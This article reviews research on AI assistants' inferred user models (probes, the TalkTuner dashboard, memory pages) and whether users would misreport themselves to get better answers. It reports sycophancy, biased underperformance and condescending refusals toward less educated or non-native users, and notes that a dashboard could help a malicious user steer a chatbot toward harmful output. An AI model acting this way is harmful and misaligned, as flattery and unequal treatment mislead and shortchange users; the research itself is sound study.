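# Will users game an AI assistant once they can see how it classifies them?

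## What an assistant infers about its user, and what counts as gaming

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They can answer the same question differently depending on who appears to be asking. The wording of a question, the facts a person has mentioned and the record of earlier chats all give hints about age, schooling, income or health. The user model is the assistant's estimate of the person it is talking to, held in its internal state or in a stored profile.

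Several companies now show users part of this estimate, and researchers have built prototypes that show more. People who can see the estimate can correct its errors. They can also engage in strategic self-presentation, which means choosing words, behaviour or settings to be classified in a particular way, truthfully or not. Gaming is the narrower case in which people make the classification less accurate to get a better outcome.

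### Stored facts and inferences

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to help her write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish memory from inference. Memory consists of fragments of what Alice typed, such as her request for help with a sick-leave email, which the system keeps word for word or in paraphrase and brings into later chats. An inference is a conclusion that she never stated. From the same request, a model can plausibly guess her position at work, how she gets on with her manager and something about her health. Little of this is in the request, and the model fills in the rest from general knowledge of workplaces and of how people write to their superiors. Monteiro and colleagues describe one step that extracts explicit facts from messages and a second that derives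 broader attributes from those facts.

Commercial products store facts about users alongside interpretations of them. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request to remember something, and ChatGPT created the rest unprompted. However, the researchers identified requests by trigger words such as "remember" and "store", so they would have counted a roundabout request as unprompted. About 84% of the entries had a direct basis in what the person had written, yet a language model labelled 52% as containing psychological content such as desires, intentions or emotions. One entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions. An entry like that is already partly an interpretation,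 but it appears on the memory page beside names and dietary preferences.

A user like Alice who wants to change the record can check a stored fact against what she remembers typing. An inference about her may be wrong, and she may not know which of her messages led to it.

### What a probe reads

An assistant never writes down most of what it infers about a user. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes an artificial way to make a model state its inferences. A user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym, then asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about themselves, and the model has to fill in fields such as gender, occupation and religion. Ordinary chats don't include such a request, so researchers look inside the model instead.

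As a language model processes text, it turns each word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list at each of its many layers. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute, such as the user's age group, from those numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for a version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released openly. They first had language models write thousands of conversations in which a role-played user had a known age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the user's last message they added an unfinished sentence, "I think the age of this user is", or its equivalent for another attribute, and recorded the activations at its final word. That gave a list *x* of 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number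 by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(θ · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights θ so that the score is high for conversations in the category, such as "adolescent", and low for the rest. On conversations held out from training, the probes' accuracy at the best layer ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

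These high accuracies do not show that the model represents its user internally. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on the text of the same conversations, using short runs of characters and words but no activations. The classifier was 92% to 98% accurate, and the probes' scores fell within its margin of error. This is not surprising, because the role-played users had been told to make the attribute show. Garg concludes that the accuracies can neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. Better evidence comes from altering the activations and checking whether the answers change, which Chen and colleagues also did.

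A second weakness, which more directly affects what a user would see, is that a display may misread ordinary conversations if its probes were trained on staged ones. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, then tested them on natural conversations. Scores fell from about 0.98 to about 0.4, where 1 is perfect, in all three models tested. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 there.

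Holmov and colleagues also point out that this kind of probe is unusual because it measures what the model infers about the user, which may differ from who the user is. A label on the screen can therefore be wrong because the probe misread the model's inference or because the inference itself was wrong, and someone looking at the label cannot easily tell which. When gaming makes a classification "less true", it makes the classification a less accurate description of the person.

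### The dashboard proposal and the displays that followed

The idea of showing users this estimate goes back to a 2023 exchange in Portuguese. *Inside the Black Box* (Weaver, 2025) recounts that the computer scientist Fernanda Viégas asked ChatGPT what to wear to a fancy work event. It recommended a suit and addressed her with masculine forms, revealing a guess about her gender that English would have hidden. When she suggested a dress, it switched to feminine forms.

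Viégas and her Harvard colleague Martin Wattenberg turned the episode into a proposal. *The System Model and the User Model* (2023) argued that chatbots should have dashboards, like those in cars, with a live readout of how the system represents the user and itself. Their case rests on a conjecture that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with. They called the essay speculative, as they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model in any large system. Their practical argument was that a 53-year-old in London would want to know if the fashion advice she was reading was meant for a teenager in Cleveland, and even more so if the advice were medical or legal.

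Viégas and Wattenberg did not think the dashboard should show everything useful. The user's inferred gender helps with clothing advice, but automated guesses about gender bring problems of their own. A coding assistant might estimate a developer's skill quite accurately, but some developers would find the figure reassuring and others would find it insulting. Viégas and Wattenberg borrowed a test from an old saying that speech should be true, necessary and kind, so accuracy alone would not be enough to justify showing an estimate.

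They also foresaw that a malicious user seeking harmful output could watch the readout and steer the chatbot towards a bad internal state more quickly. They judged that the benefits outweighed this risk, just as a speedometer is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to speed. According to Weaver, participants at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center also worried about malicious actors, and added that some probes reflect stereotypes more than insight. The essay did not discuss the more ordinary case of a user who wants nothing forbidden but poses as someone else to get a better answer.

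A display is any interface that shows users part of the user model, and existing displays differ considerably in what they reveal. A dashboard, such as Chen and colleagues' TalkTuner prototype, updates during the chat. It lists the four attributes with a confidence percentage for each and lets the user hold any of them at a chosen value.

Commercial assistants offer an editable memory or profile page instead. ChatGPT users can highlight a passage in their memory summary and type a correction (OpenAI, *Memory in ChatGPT*). Claude's memory page lets people read, edit or delete entries by topic, and by default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and beliefs (Anthropic, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*). Google's Gemini gained a similar page by November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*). These pages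 show only part of the stored text. OpenAI, for example, describes its summary as a high-level view that may omit details. Editing a page changes what the assistant carries into the next conversation, but not what the model infers from how that conversation goes.

The simplest display is a notice that the service has placed an account in a category, for instance that it will treat the account holder as a minor. The notice may give no score or reasons. An estimate that a user is a minor is a protective classification, an inference that a service uses to restrict or safeguard a user.

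### Five things a user may do

Suppose that after the sick-leave email, Alice's assistant shows her three inferences: that she is a junior employee, that her relationship with her manager is strained, and that she has a long-term illness. She could respond in several ways.

She can correct an error by deleting the assistant's inference that she has a long-term illness, when she only has a cold. She can experiment by setting her rank to "director" to see whether the draft becomes less apologetic, then setting it back. She can withhold information by asking for a leave-request template next time without giving a reason. She can emphasise something true, such as her eleven years with the company, which may raise the estimate of her rank. Or she can misreport her role, claiming to run the department because she expects department heads to get better drafts.

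Only misreporting is plainly gaming. Correcting a classification makes it more accurate. Experimenting makes it false for a short time so that the user can learn how the system behaves, but if Alice keeps the setting because she likes the director's draft, she is now misreporting. Users often withhold information for privacy. Monteiro and colleagues found that some ChatGPT users wanted wrong inferences corrected, while others accepted an accurate inference but wanted to limit who could use it. Still, a user can leave a flattering mistake uncorrected, or choose true facts that together give a false impression. Some of these cases are gaming and others are not, but there is no sharp line between the two.

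The assistant's operator has a harder problem than Alice because it sees only the edit. A change from "junior" to "senior" looks the same in the logs whether it corrects a mistake or introduces one. The number of profile edits is therefore a poor measure of how often people game their profiles, unless someone also knows whether the edits are accurate.

A user who games a classification isn't necessarily at fault. If an assistant gives fuller answers to men, a woman who tells it she is a man has gamed the classification, but the defect is in the assistant.

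### Seeing the result and seeing the rule

The rule relating what people write to the label they receive determines which cues count and how heavily. Most displays show the resulting label, such as "income: low, 80%", but not the rule. Some also show part of the evidence. ChatGPT can list, under a reply, the past chats, saved memories or files that contributed to it, although OpenAI cautions that the list may not show every factor. The Reflective Layer, a research tool by Monteiro and colleagues, links each inference to the messages behind it, but this still doesn't reveal the rule. Alice would learn that her sick-leave email led to the label "strained relationship with manager", but not whether the cue was the apologetic tone or the fact that she wanted help with the email at all.

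A live dashboard shows only results, but it shows them quickly, so a patient user can work towards the rule by repeatedly rephrasing the question and checking the percentage. Publishing the probe itself would be of limited help, because its rule is a set of 5,120 weights on activations, and no single weight corresponds to a word a user could use or avoid. A text classifier like Garg's would be easier to act on, since its inputs are pieces of ordinary writing. If the display also lets the user set the attribute directly, as TalkTuner does, the user doesn't need to know the rule.

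### Knowledge, cost and gain

Whether a person who could game a display has reason to do so depends on three quantities. One is what the user knows, which fixes the chance *p* that a given change of words or settings will move the classification as intended. Another is the manipulation cost *C*, what the person gives up in effort, money or usefulness to change how they are classified. The last is the gain *G*, how much better the outcome would be under the new classification. Someone who weighs these up will misreport when

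p × G > C

A display mainly raises *p*. An edit button or slider lowers *C*, sometimes to a single click. Neither changes *G*, which depends on how differently the assistant treats different people, though a display may let users discover that difference.

With an assistant, *G* is often negative. Every loan applicant wants to look creditworthy, but a 60-year-old who poses as a 25-year-old gets an exercise plan meant for a younger person. The harm can also come later. OpenAI notes that deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, so a false statement made to get one answer may affect later answers until the user finds and removes the memory. Protective classifications reverse the incentive. A teenager whom a service correctly labels a minor may lose access to something as a result, and so has a motive to escape the label that Alice, with her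 cold, mostly lacks.

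## What users did when shown the model's picture of them

Researchers have shown people displays of this kind several times, though never with much at stake. The TalkTuner study by Chen and colleagues comes closest to the situation in question, because participants could see and change a chatbot's estimate of them during a conversation. The chatbot was the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023 that current assistants have long surpassed. Its particular biases are therefore out of date, but its users' reactions may be less so.

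### Reading an estimate and setting it

TalkTuner needed two sets of probes, one for the readout and one for the controls. The researchers trained both on the same 13,900 role-played conversations, which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 itself had written. To check the labels, they had GPT-4 guess the user's traits from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. GPT-4 could rarely tell a user's education unless the user stated it, so those labels went unchecked. The researchers dropped a third gender category because the generated conversations confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

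The reading probes use the activations at the end of the sentence that the researchers add, where the model is about to name the trait. The control probes use the activations at the end of the user's own last message, where the model is about to answer the request. To change the user model, TalkTuner adds a multiple of the control probe's weights to the activations:

x′ = x + N · θ

θ stands for the control probe's weights and N for the strength of the change. Chen and colleagues set N to 8 and made the change in ten of the model's middle and later layers, repeating it until the reply was complete. The text of the conversation stays the same.

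To test whether this worked, the researchers wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might reasonably depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question under two opposite settings, for example "older adult" and "adolescent". GPT-4 then matched each answer to the kind of user it suited, and guessing would be right half the time.

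| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the trait, reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Accuracy in reading the trait, control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Success in changing the answer, reading probes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Success in changing the answer, control probes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The reading probes were slightly better at reading, but the control probes were clearly better at steering. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because the control probes learned from activations in which the model was preparing to handle many different requests. The percentage on the dashboard and the control beside it are therefore based on different measurements.

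A high success rate shows only that GPT-4 could tell the two answers apart, and both could still be equally good. But some of the changes did matter. The chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about transport to Hawaii. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights.

Arrows beside each confidence bar on the dashboard let the user pin that attribute at 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. In the earlier inequality, pinning brings *p* close to 1 and *C* close to zero, so even a very small gain would make a false setting worthwhile.

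### Nineteen people at the dashboard

Chen and colleagues recruited 11 women and 8 men, nearly all under 35. Sixteen were students or researchers, and nine had doctorates. Each person did three tasks: choosing an outfit for a friend's birthday party, planning a trip and designing an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with a read-only dashboard, and one with the dashboard and its controls. They thought aloud as they worked, then filled out questionnaires and gave a short interview.

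The readout was often wrong at first and improved as people wrote more. After six turns it matched what participants had reported about their age, gender and education 78% of the time. The researchers had not asked about socioeconomic status, so they could not check that estimate. Averaged over all turns, accuracy was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women. With so few people the gap may be chance, but the individual errors follow a pattern. Of the six women whose conversations ran longer than four turns, the probes classified three as male, and two of those three as having little schooling. One of the three had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had written that she owned no dresses.

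The chatbot also misclassified some men. One kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot had classified him as a woman. The label was wrong, but it explained the answers he was getting. Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times, which is some evidence that the dashboard showed what the chatbot was acting on, even when it misdescribed the user.

Participants wanted to use the controls in future (an average of 6.0 on a seven-point scale) and to see the user model (6.1). They valued the controls most when the estimate was wrong, and five said, without being asked, that clicking was easier than typing their details into a prompt.

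Users corrected errors, but many also set the dashboard to describe somebody else and watched the answer change, as Alice did when she briefly made herself a director. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days, a bias the researchers had not anticipated. Another participant found that changing the education level or socioeconomic status made the answer much shorter. Nearly half the group noticed some biased responses, often by choosing an identity that wasn't theirs.

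The closest case to gaming was a woman who pinned her gender to male and got better answers. She told the interviewers it made her sad that "the settings to get a better answer didn't actually match my profile". Three other participants found that the male setting produced longer and more detailed replies. Keeping that setting to get better answers would count as gaming, but Chen and colleagues do not report whether she kept it.

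Two of the women whom the probes had misclassified as male were among those who found the answers more detailed under the male setting. Correcting the mistake can give such a user worse answers. She can benefit by leaving the error alone, without entering anything false, and a log of edits would not show her choice.

Users might also avoid entering the truth for reasons unrelated to getting better answers. One participant pointed out that a poor person might find it uncomfortable to mark their own status as low. Five said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's guesses about them, although some of them were also glad that they could see the guesses. Another participant said that the dashboard made them analyse how they had been speaking. This could lead people to change their wording, but the study did not track whether anyone did.

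### Reading inferences from one's own history

TalkTuner's participants were acting out scenarios, so the chatbot had little information about their lives. Monteiro and colleagues instead had eighteen regular ChatGPT users upload their exported histories to the Reflective Layer, a tool that processed up to 100 recent conversations per person and listed what a language model could infer from them. In each of six categories, such as relationships or goals, participants chose one inference that stood out, and the tool added the one it had scored as most sensitive. One participant was one inference short, which left 215 to rate.

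The most common reaction was curiosity. When asked afterwards how they felt, participants averaged 4.3 out of 5 for "interested" and 1.7 for "upset". They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one.

The discomfort had two main sources. In 22 cases, people found the inference both inaccurate and uncomfortable. For example, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that one participant had pasted in as a fact about that person, and treated another's single request as a lasting habit. In 15 cases, the inference was accurate but people still disliked it, often because it touched on something sensitive, such as gender identity or unpublished research. Participants also complained that the system held more information about them than it needed, and they judged 23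 of the 166 accurate inferences to be of little use to it.

People wanted errors corrected, and they also cared who would use an inference. Their comfort averaged 3.75 out of 5 with the AI company using an inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 with advertisers using it to choose ads, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act on their behalf.

Wanting to restrict an accurate inference is different from wanting to be misclassified, but it could lead to behavior that looks like gaming if the display offers no way to restrict the inference. A user who can only edit or delete may delete a true statement, or replace it with a false one, to keep it from advertisers. The study could not show whether people would do this, because participants expressed preferences and drew sketches but edited nothing. The inferences also came from the researchers' own software, which approximates what an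 assistant might conclude, so nothing participants said could change the answers ChatGPT later gave them.

### Studies that recorded what people changed

A few later studies did record users' edits or settings. The only one with field data suggests that most people don't change the record. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where an AI agent interviews a person, keeps a memory of their views and then takes part in group deliberations for them. Users can edit the memory and everything the agent has written on their behalf, and a weekly email points them to a contribution that may misrepresent them. Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the site, 8 had ever revised one.

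Users of such a site could conceivably benefit from misreporting their opinions, since an exaggerated opinion might pull the group's final statement towards their own view. The low number of revisions doesn't rule this out, because a person can exaggerate in the interview and then have nothing to revise. The motives for the revisions that did occur are also unclear. Low and colleagues note that the platform cannot distinguish a user who is correcting the agent from one who has changed their mind, and they propose asking users which it is when they edit.

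Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, watched people argue with a profile in detail. Twenty employees of one organisation let a language model read 90 days of their meeting transcripts and work chats and score them on a standard questionnaire about communication style. They had first scored themselves on the same questionnaire. They then compared the two sets of scores, with quotations from their own messages as evidence, and discussed them aloud. The researchers classified 411 of these reviews and caution that the counts are approximate:

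- In 141, the participant agreed with the model.
- In 142, the participant rejected the model's score and kept their own.
- In 42, the participant settled on something in between. (Elsewhere the paper gives 99 for this group.)
- In 31, the participant adopted the model's score.
- In 55, there was no clear decision.

Participants rejected the model's score about as often as they accepted it, but neither response alone shows whether they were being honest or strategic. Those who rejected a score may have been correcting a real error, since the model took sarcasm literally, attributed other people's remarks to a meeting's host, and overrated how precisely people communicate by 1.7 points on a five-point scale. Some participants raised their ratings of themselves after seeing the evidence and concluded that they had been too hard on themselves. They may have been right, or they may have found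 a flattering score easy to accept.

The interviews contain the clearest signs of strategic self-presentation in any of these studies. The profile was meant to instruct an agent that would write to colleagues in the participant's name, so people had an audience in mind. One participant wanted to appear less sentimental and less worried at work than the messages showed. Another said that a structured style was how they wanted to come across, not who they were. Shang and colleagues report that many participants wanted a representation that was not exactly like them, and suggest letting users play down traits they would rather not show in a given setting. With an assistant that only answers questions, the same people would have less reason to hide such traits. Participants also had nothing to gain in the study from revising a score, because the sample replies they later judged came from the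 unrevised profile.

In a small experiment reported in *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025) asked 14 people to rate their own preferences, for instance between budget and luxury gifts. The participants then planned gifts, holidays, restaurant visits and meals with several versions of a chatbot. One version let them set the preference with a slider, and another inferred it from the conversation and displayed it as a percentage. The slider settings were closer to people's earlier ratings than the inferred values were, so people seem to have used the slider to describe themselves accurately.

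That is to be expected when lying brings no benefit. A person who likes cheap restaurants gains nothing by telling a chatbot otherwise, whereas a person's age or income can affect which options they are offered, whatever they prefer. Reactions to the displayed percentage were mixed. One participant found it helpful to watch the chatbot adjust, one ignored the figure as too much information, and one felt judged by it. Bo and colleagues also heard requests to let users edit the inferred value.

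### The missing comparison

The larger experiments with displays have not tested how users respond to a model of themselves. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 246 people to chat with or without a live chart of the chatbot's own traits, such as flattery and toxicity. Those who saw a chart were better at anticipating and judging the chatbot's behaviour. As Karny and colleagues point out, their chart shows a model of the system, whereas TalkTuner showed a model of the user, so nobody in their experiment had a classification of themselves to improve.

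*Neural Transparency* (2025), an earlier study by the same researchers, offers evidence on whether seeing a display makes people revise their instructions more. About 80 participants wrote instructions for their own chatbot, and some saw a chart of the traits those instructions would produce. Those who saw the chart wrote 1.64 versions on average, and those who didn't wrote 1.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may care more about a label attached to themselves than one attached to a chatbot.

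Other researchers have noted this gap. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) lists an adjustable dashboard of a model's assumptions about its user as future work. *Beyond PII* (2025), in which people rewrote synthetic texts to hide personal traits, calls for studies that follow users through everyday conversations.

TalkTuner and the Reflective Layer do not show whether users would describe themselves falsely to gain an advantage, partly because the studies were small. With 19 participants, even a finding of no gaming would have been compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. More importantly, participants had little to gain. They were not going to wear the outfit or take the trip, their settings did not carry over after the study, and a researcher was listening. Participants could have tried a false identity out of curiosity alone, so the false settings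 that did occur are weak evidence of what people would do for advantage. Neither study compared how people describe themselves when honesty benefits them with how they describe themselves when a false description does.

An experiment on gaming would need facts about each participant that researchers can verify, such as age or income, and an answer or service that is better under one classification than another. Researchers would randomly assign who sees the user model and vary whether a false classification benefits the participant. They would record how participants word their messages, what they edit in the user model, and which errors they notice but leave in place. They would also follow participants long enough for a false entry to affect later answers. They could then count how many classifications became less accurate when participants could see the user model, and how many of those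 changes depended on the benefit.

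## How wording moves the inference, and how the inference moves the answer

Estimating the main factors in gaming doesn't require a full experiment. Researchers have measured how easily a change of wording changes a classification, which bears on how much effort manipulation takes. They have also measured how much answers differ between users, which bears on how much a user could gain from manipulation.

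### One edit at a time

In an informal experiment from August 2026, the experimenter changed one feature at a time in 48 neutral messages on everyday topics such as travel, cooking and tech support. Changes included adding an emoji, inserting slang and making the grammar more complex. This produced 520 pairs of messages. Probes on Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, then estimated the user's age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood from both versions.

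| Edit | Label | How often the label flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Adding one emoji | Gender | 15% of relevant messages, always from male to female |
| Adding one emoji | Socioeconomic status | 25% of pairs |
| Adding a luxury word such as "five-star" | Socioeconomic status | 6 of 10 pairs |
| Adding a budget word such as "cheapest" | Socioeconomic status | 1 of 16 pairs |
| Adding typos | Education | 8% of pairs, nearly always downwards |
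| Dropping capitals or punctuation | Education | 7% of pairs, downwards |

More complex grammar tended to raise the education estimate. Writing out contractions or switching between American and British spelling barely changed any of the five estimates.

These edits take seconds, but none of them works reliably. A label flips only when an edit pushes the probe's weighted total past the midpoint between two labels. A neutral message scored 0.94 for male, which corresponds to a total of about 2.75. Adding "As a dad of three" raised the total to 5.5, a score of 0.996, while "As a mum of three" lowered it to 0, a score of 0.50. Both phrases moved the total by the same amount, but the second only reached the midpoint because the neutral message started so far on the male side. An emoji moved the total by 0.62 on average, enough to lower a neutral message's score from 0.94 to about 0.89. On a dashboard,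 the user would usually see the percentage fall but the label stay the same.

Users can't easily guess which words will help, either. "My husband and I" scored 0.97 for male, slightly above "My wife and I" at 0.95. The experimenter suspects this order is chance, but a woman who mentioned her husband to correct the label would still have seen it move the wrong way. Edits also have side effects. The emoji that shifts gender can shift socioeconomic status too, and a traveller who writes "five-star" to look wealthy has also asked for an expensive hotel.

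The experimenter retrained the probes on three other models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and repeated all 520 comparisons. The ranking of which edits moved which estimates most was very similar to the original, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). The sizes of the effects varied more. On two of the models, the emoji's effect on the gender estimate was less than half as strong as in the original.

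Some of this agreement may come from the probes' training data. Following the TalkTuner recipe, the probes learned from role-played conversations. When Garg trained the text-only classifier only on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama 2, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned one model's writing style. If the models that wrote the conversations gave their female characters more emoji, probes on any model would learn to associate emoji with female users.

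### What a name or a hobby gives away

This problem is smaller in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), because the researchers tested their probes on cues that the training messages did not contain. They trained the probes on 2,500 short messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright. Each message also mentioned someone who differed from the user, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to track the user rather than anyone else in the text. The researchers then gave four open models messages that revealed only a name, a job or a taste.

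The probes still picked up the missing attributes. In the French model Magistral, the probe correctly ordered pairs of one typically male and one typically female first name 98.9% of the time. In the three larger models, the gender reading for a job closely followed the actual share of women in it, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87. The class reading followed hourly pay less closely, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.70. One model's ordering of sports, foods, cars and other items by gender and race matched the judgements of 398 Americans for about 80% of pairs.

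So it is much easier to nudge an estimate than to hide an attribute altogether. The 2024 post *Language Models Model Us* makes the same point with real people's writing. It gave GPT-3.5 about 300 words from each of several hundred dating profiles, and the model guessed the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time and college education 79% of the time, but age only 66% of the time. In one check, the post excluded every profile containing words that gave away the writer's gender, and accuracy on gender only dropped from 90% to 88%.

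A plain statement about context may affect even a recent model's inference more than careful rewording does. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six models recognise a writer's age. Labelling the texts as coming from a community-college biology final significantly lowered the accuracy of Claude Fable 5, which otherwise made few mistakes, while a neutral label did not. Three of the other models were already close to guessing, so the label could not lower their accuracy much.

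### When the label moves and the answer doesn't

Changing the model's estimate of a user helps that user only if the answer depends on the estimate. A probe can read information that is present in the activations but has little influence on what the model writes. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, found an extreme case in Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. He compared how the model internally arranged demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats under 30, with how those groups had answered American opinion surveys. At some places inside the model the two arrangements matched quite well, with correlations of up to 0.63. But replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted survey answers by less than 2% of their error. Someone watching a probe would have seen the model register a different person while the answer stayed nearly the same. Predicting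 surveys is a different task from advising a user, so the figure may not apply to assistants.

The probe can also be at fault. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines probes that read the birth years of named people from Llama 2's activations. Earlier research had already found a direction in those activations that changes the year the model gives. So if pushing the activations along a probe's direction doesn't change the answer, the problem is in the probe. The paper concludes that probes trained without regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme weights, tend to pick out features that fail this test.

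A control can even do the opposite of what its label suggests. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* describes training probes for what a user seems to want and pushing the activations of two Llama models along them. Strengthening "seeking emotional support" made the replies more validating, as expected, but strengthening "seeking objectivity" made them vaguer and more hedged. A user who turned up a slider with that name to get a straight answer would probably get a less direct one.

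In one example from the August experiment, the estimate does seem to have driven the answer. The user asked how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding an emoji changed the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, and the reply focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but pushed the activations back towards male, the reassurance disappeared. This is the right kind of test, and the result agrees with TalkTuner's interventions. But it is a single conversation, and the emoji moved the probe's total about seven times as far as emoji did on average.

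### Who gets the worse answer

In 2024 some users had good reason to want a different classification. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions, with and without a short biography of the user. On questions about common misconceptions, all three models were less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers than with no biography. On science questions the drops were smaller, and GPT-4's were too small to distinguish from chance.

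Claude 3 Opus also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The reason given in one refusal was that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience in a small village. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's responses to less educated users and under 1% of those to highly educated ones. They acknowledge that the biographies, most of them machine-written, were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. Newer models have replaced all three models they tested. The way users reveal an identity also matters. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open models responded differently when users stated an identity than when they only wrote in a dialect associated with it.

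More recent measurements still find differences, some of them harder for users to see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti had GPT-5 choose between stereotypically male and stereotypically female occupations for a user whose stored memory mentioned only a favourite sport. It recommended the male occupation 83% of the time for sports typically played by men and 63% of the time for sports typically played by women. Yet when users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time and asked for other information. A woman who avoided mentioning her gender could therefore still have been stereotyped because of her hobbies.

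More fluent requests also tend to get better answers. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a language model translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at controlled levels of skill, and gave 5,000 of the translations to 34 open-weight models. The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies, but a poorly organised request with a thin vocabulary tended to get a reply with the same weaknesses. Each one-point improvement on one of the four-point fluency scales went with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. Going from the bottom to the top of the most influential fluency scale would therefore correspond to a gain of about 0.4 points, twice the gain Zhou and colleagues estimate from using a model ten times larger. A language model graded the answers, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human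 graders.

The user model may have little to do with this last effect, because a muddled request is harder to answer well, whoever sends it. A non-native speaker who polishes a request makes it clearer, and that isn't gaming even if the education estimate also rises. For the same reason, someone who changes only the label on a dashboard may miss the improvement from better wording.

### Agreement the user did not earn

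Personalisation can also make an assistant sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they seem to want to hear. Cheng (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models 3,298 test messages designed to tempt them into agreeing. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when a model failed to question a claim it should have questioned. Some versions of the messages began with a one-paragraph profile of the invented sender. The sender's profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The sender's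 profile had a smaller effect, 3.9 points, when a long conversation about science and mathematics separated it from the test message.

These results come from invented people and messages written to provoke the fault, so they do not show how often it happens in ordinary use. They do suggest that a user who wants less flattery does not need a false profile, since an empty one should work about as well. Wrong agreement varied more with the user's manner than with the profile. Without any profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

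Claiming expertise appears to influence a model's agreement much less than stating a belief does. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models endorsed a wrong answer 64% of the time on average once the user had said they believed it. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced learner changed the rate by no more than 4.4% in any model. Posing as an expert to get a mistaken idea confirmed therefore adds little to simply stating the idea.

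A more accurate inference about the user would sometimes reduce sycophancy. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions* compared what crowdworkers expect from people and from AI, using messages that subtly invite reassurance. Crowdworkers thought the writer wanted validation or comfort in 94% of these messages when one person wrote them to another, but in only 58% when they imagined sending them to an AI. The models' estimates were closer to the expectations for human conversation. Many users who changed "wants reassurance" to "wants information" would therefore be correcting a mistake, and they might well get a better answer.

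### Posing as an expert

Suppose Alice has a cold and is tired of warnings, so she falsely tells the assistant that she is a pharmacist and asks how much paracetamol she can take with her cold remedy. The assistant might give the maximum daily dose and leave out that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, since a pharmacist would know that. Alice could then take too much, even if everything in the reply was correct. A display showing "health professional, 95%" would make matters worse, because she would take it as a sign that her claim had worked.

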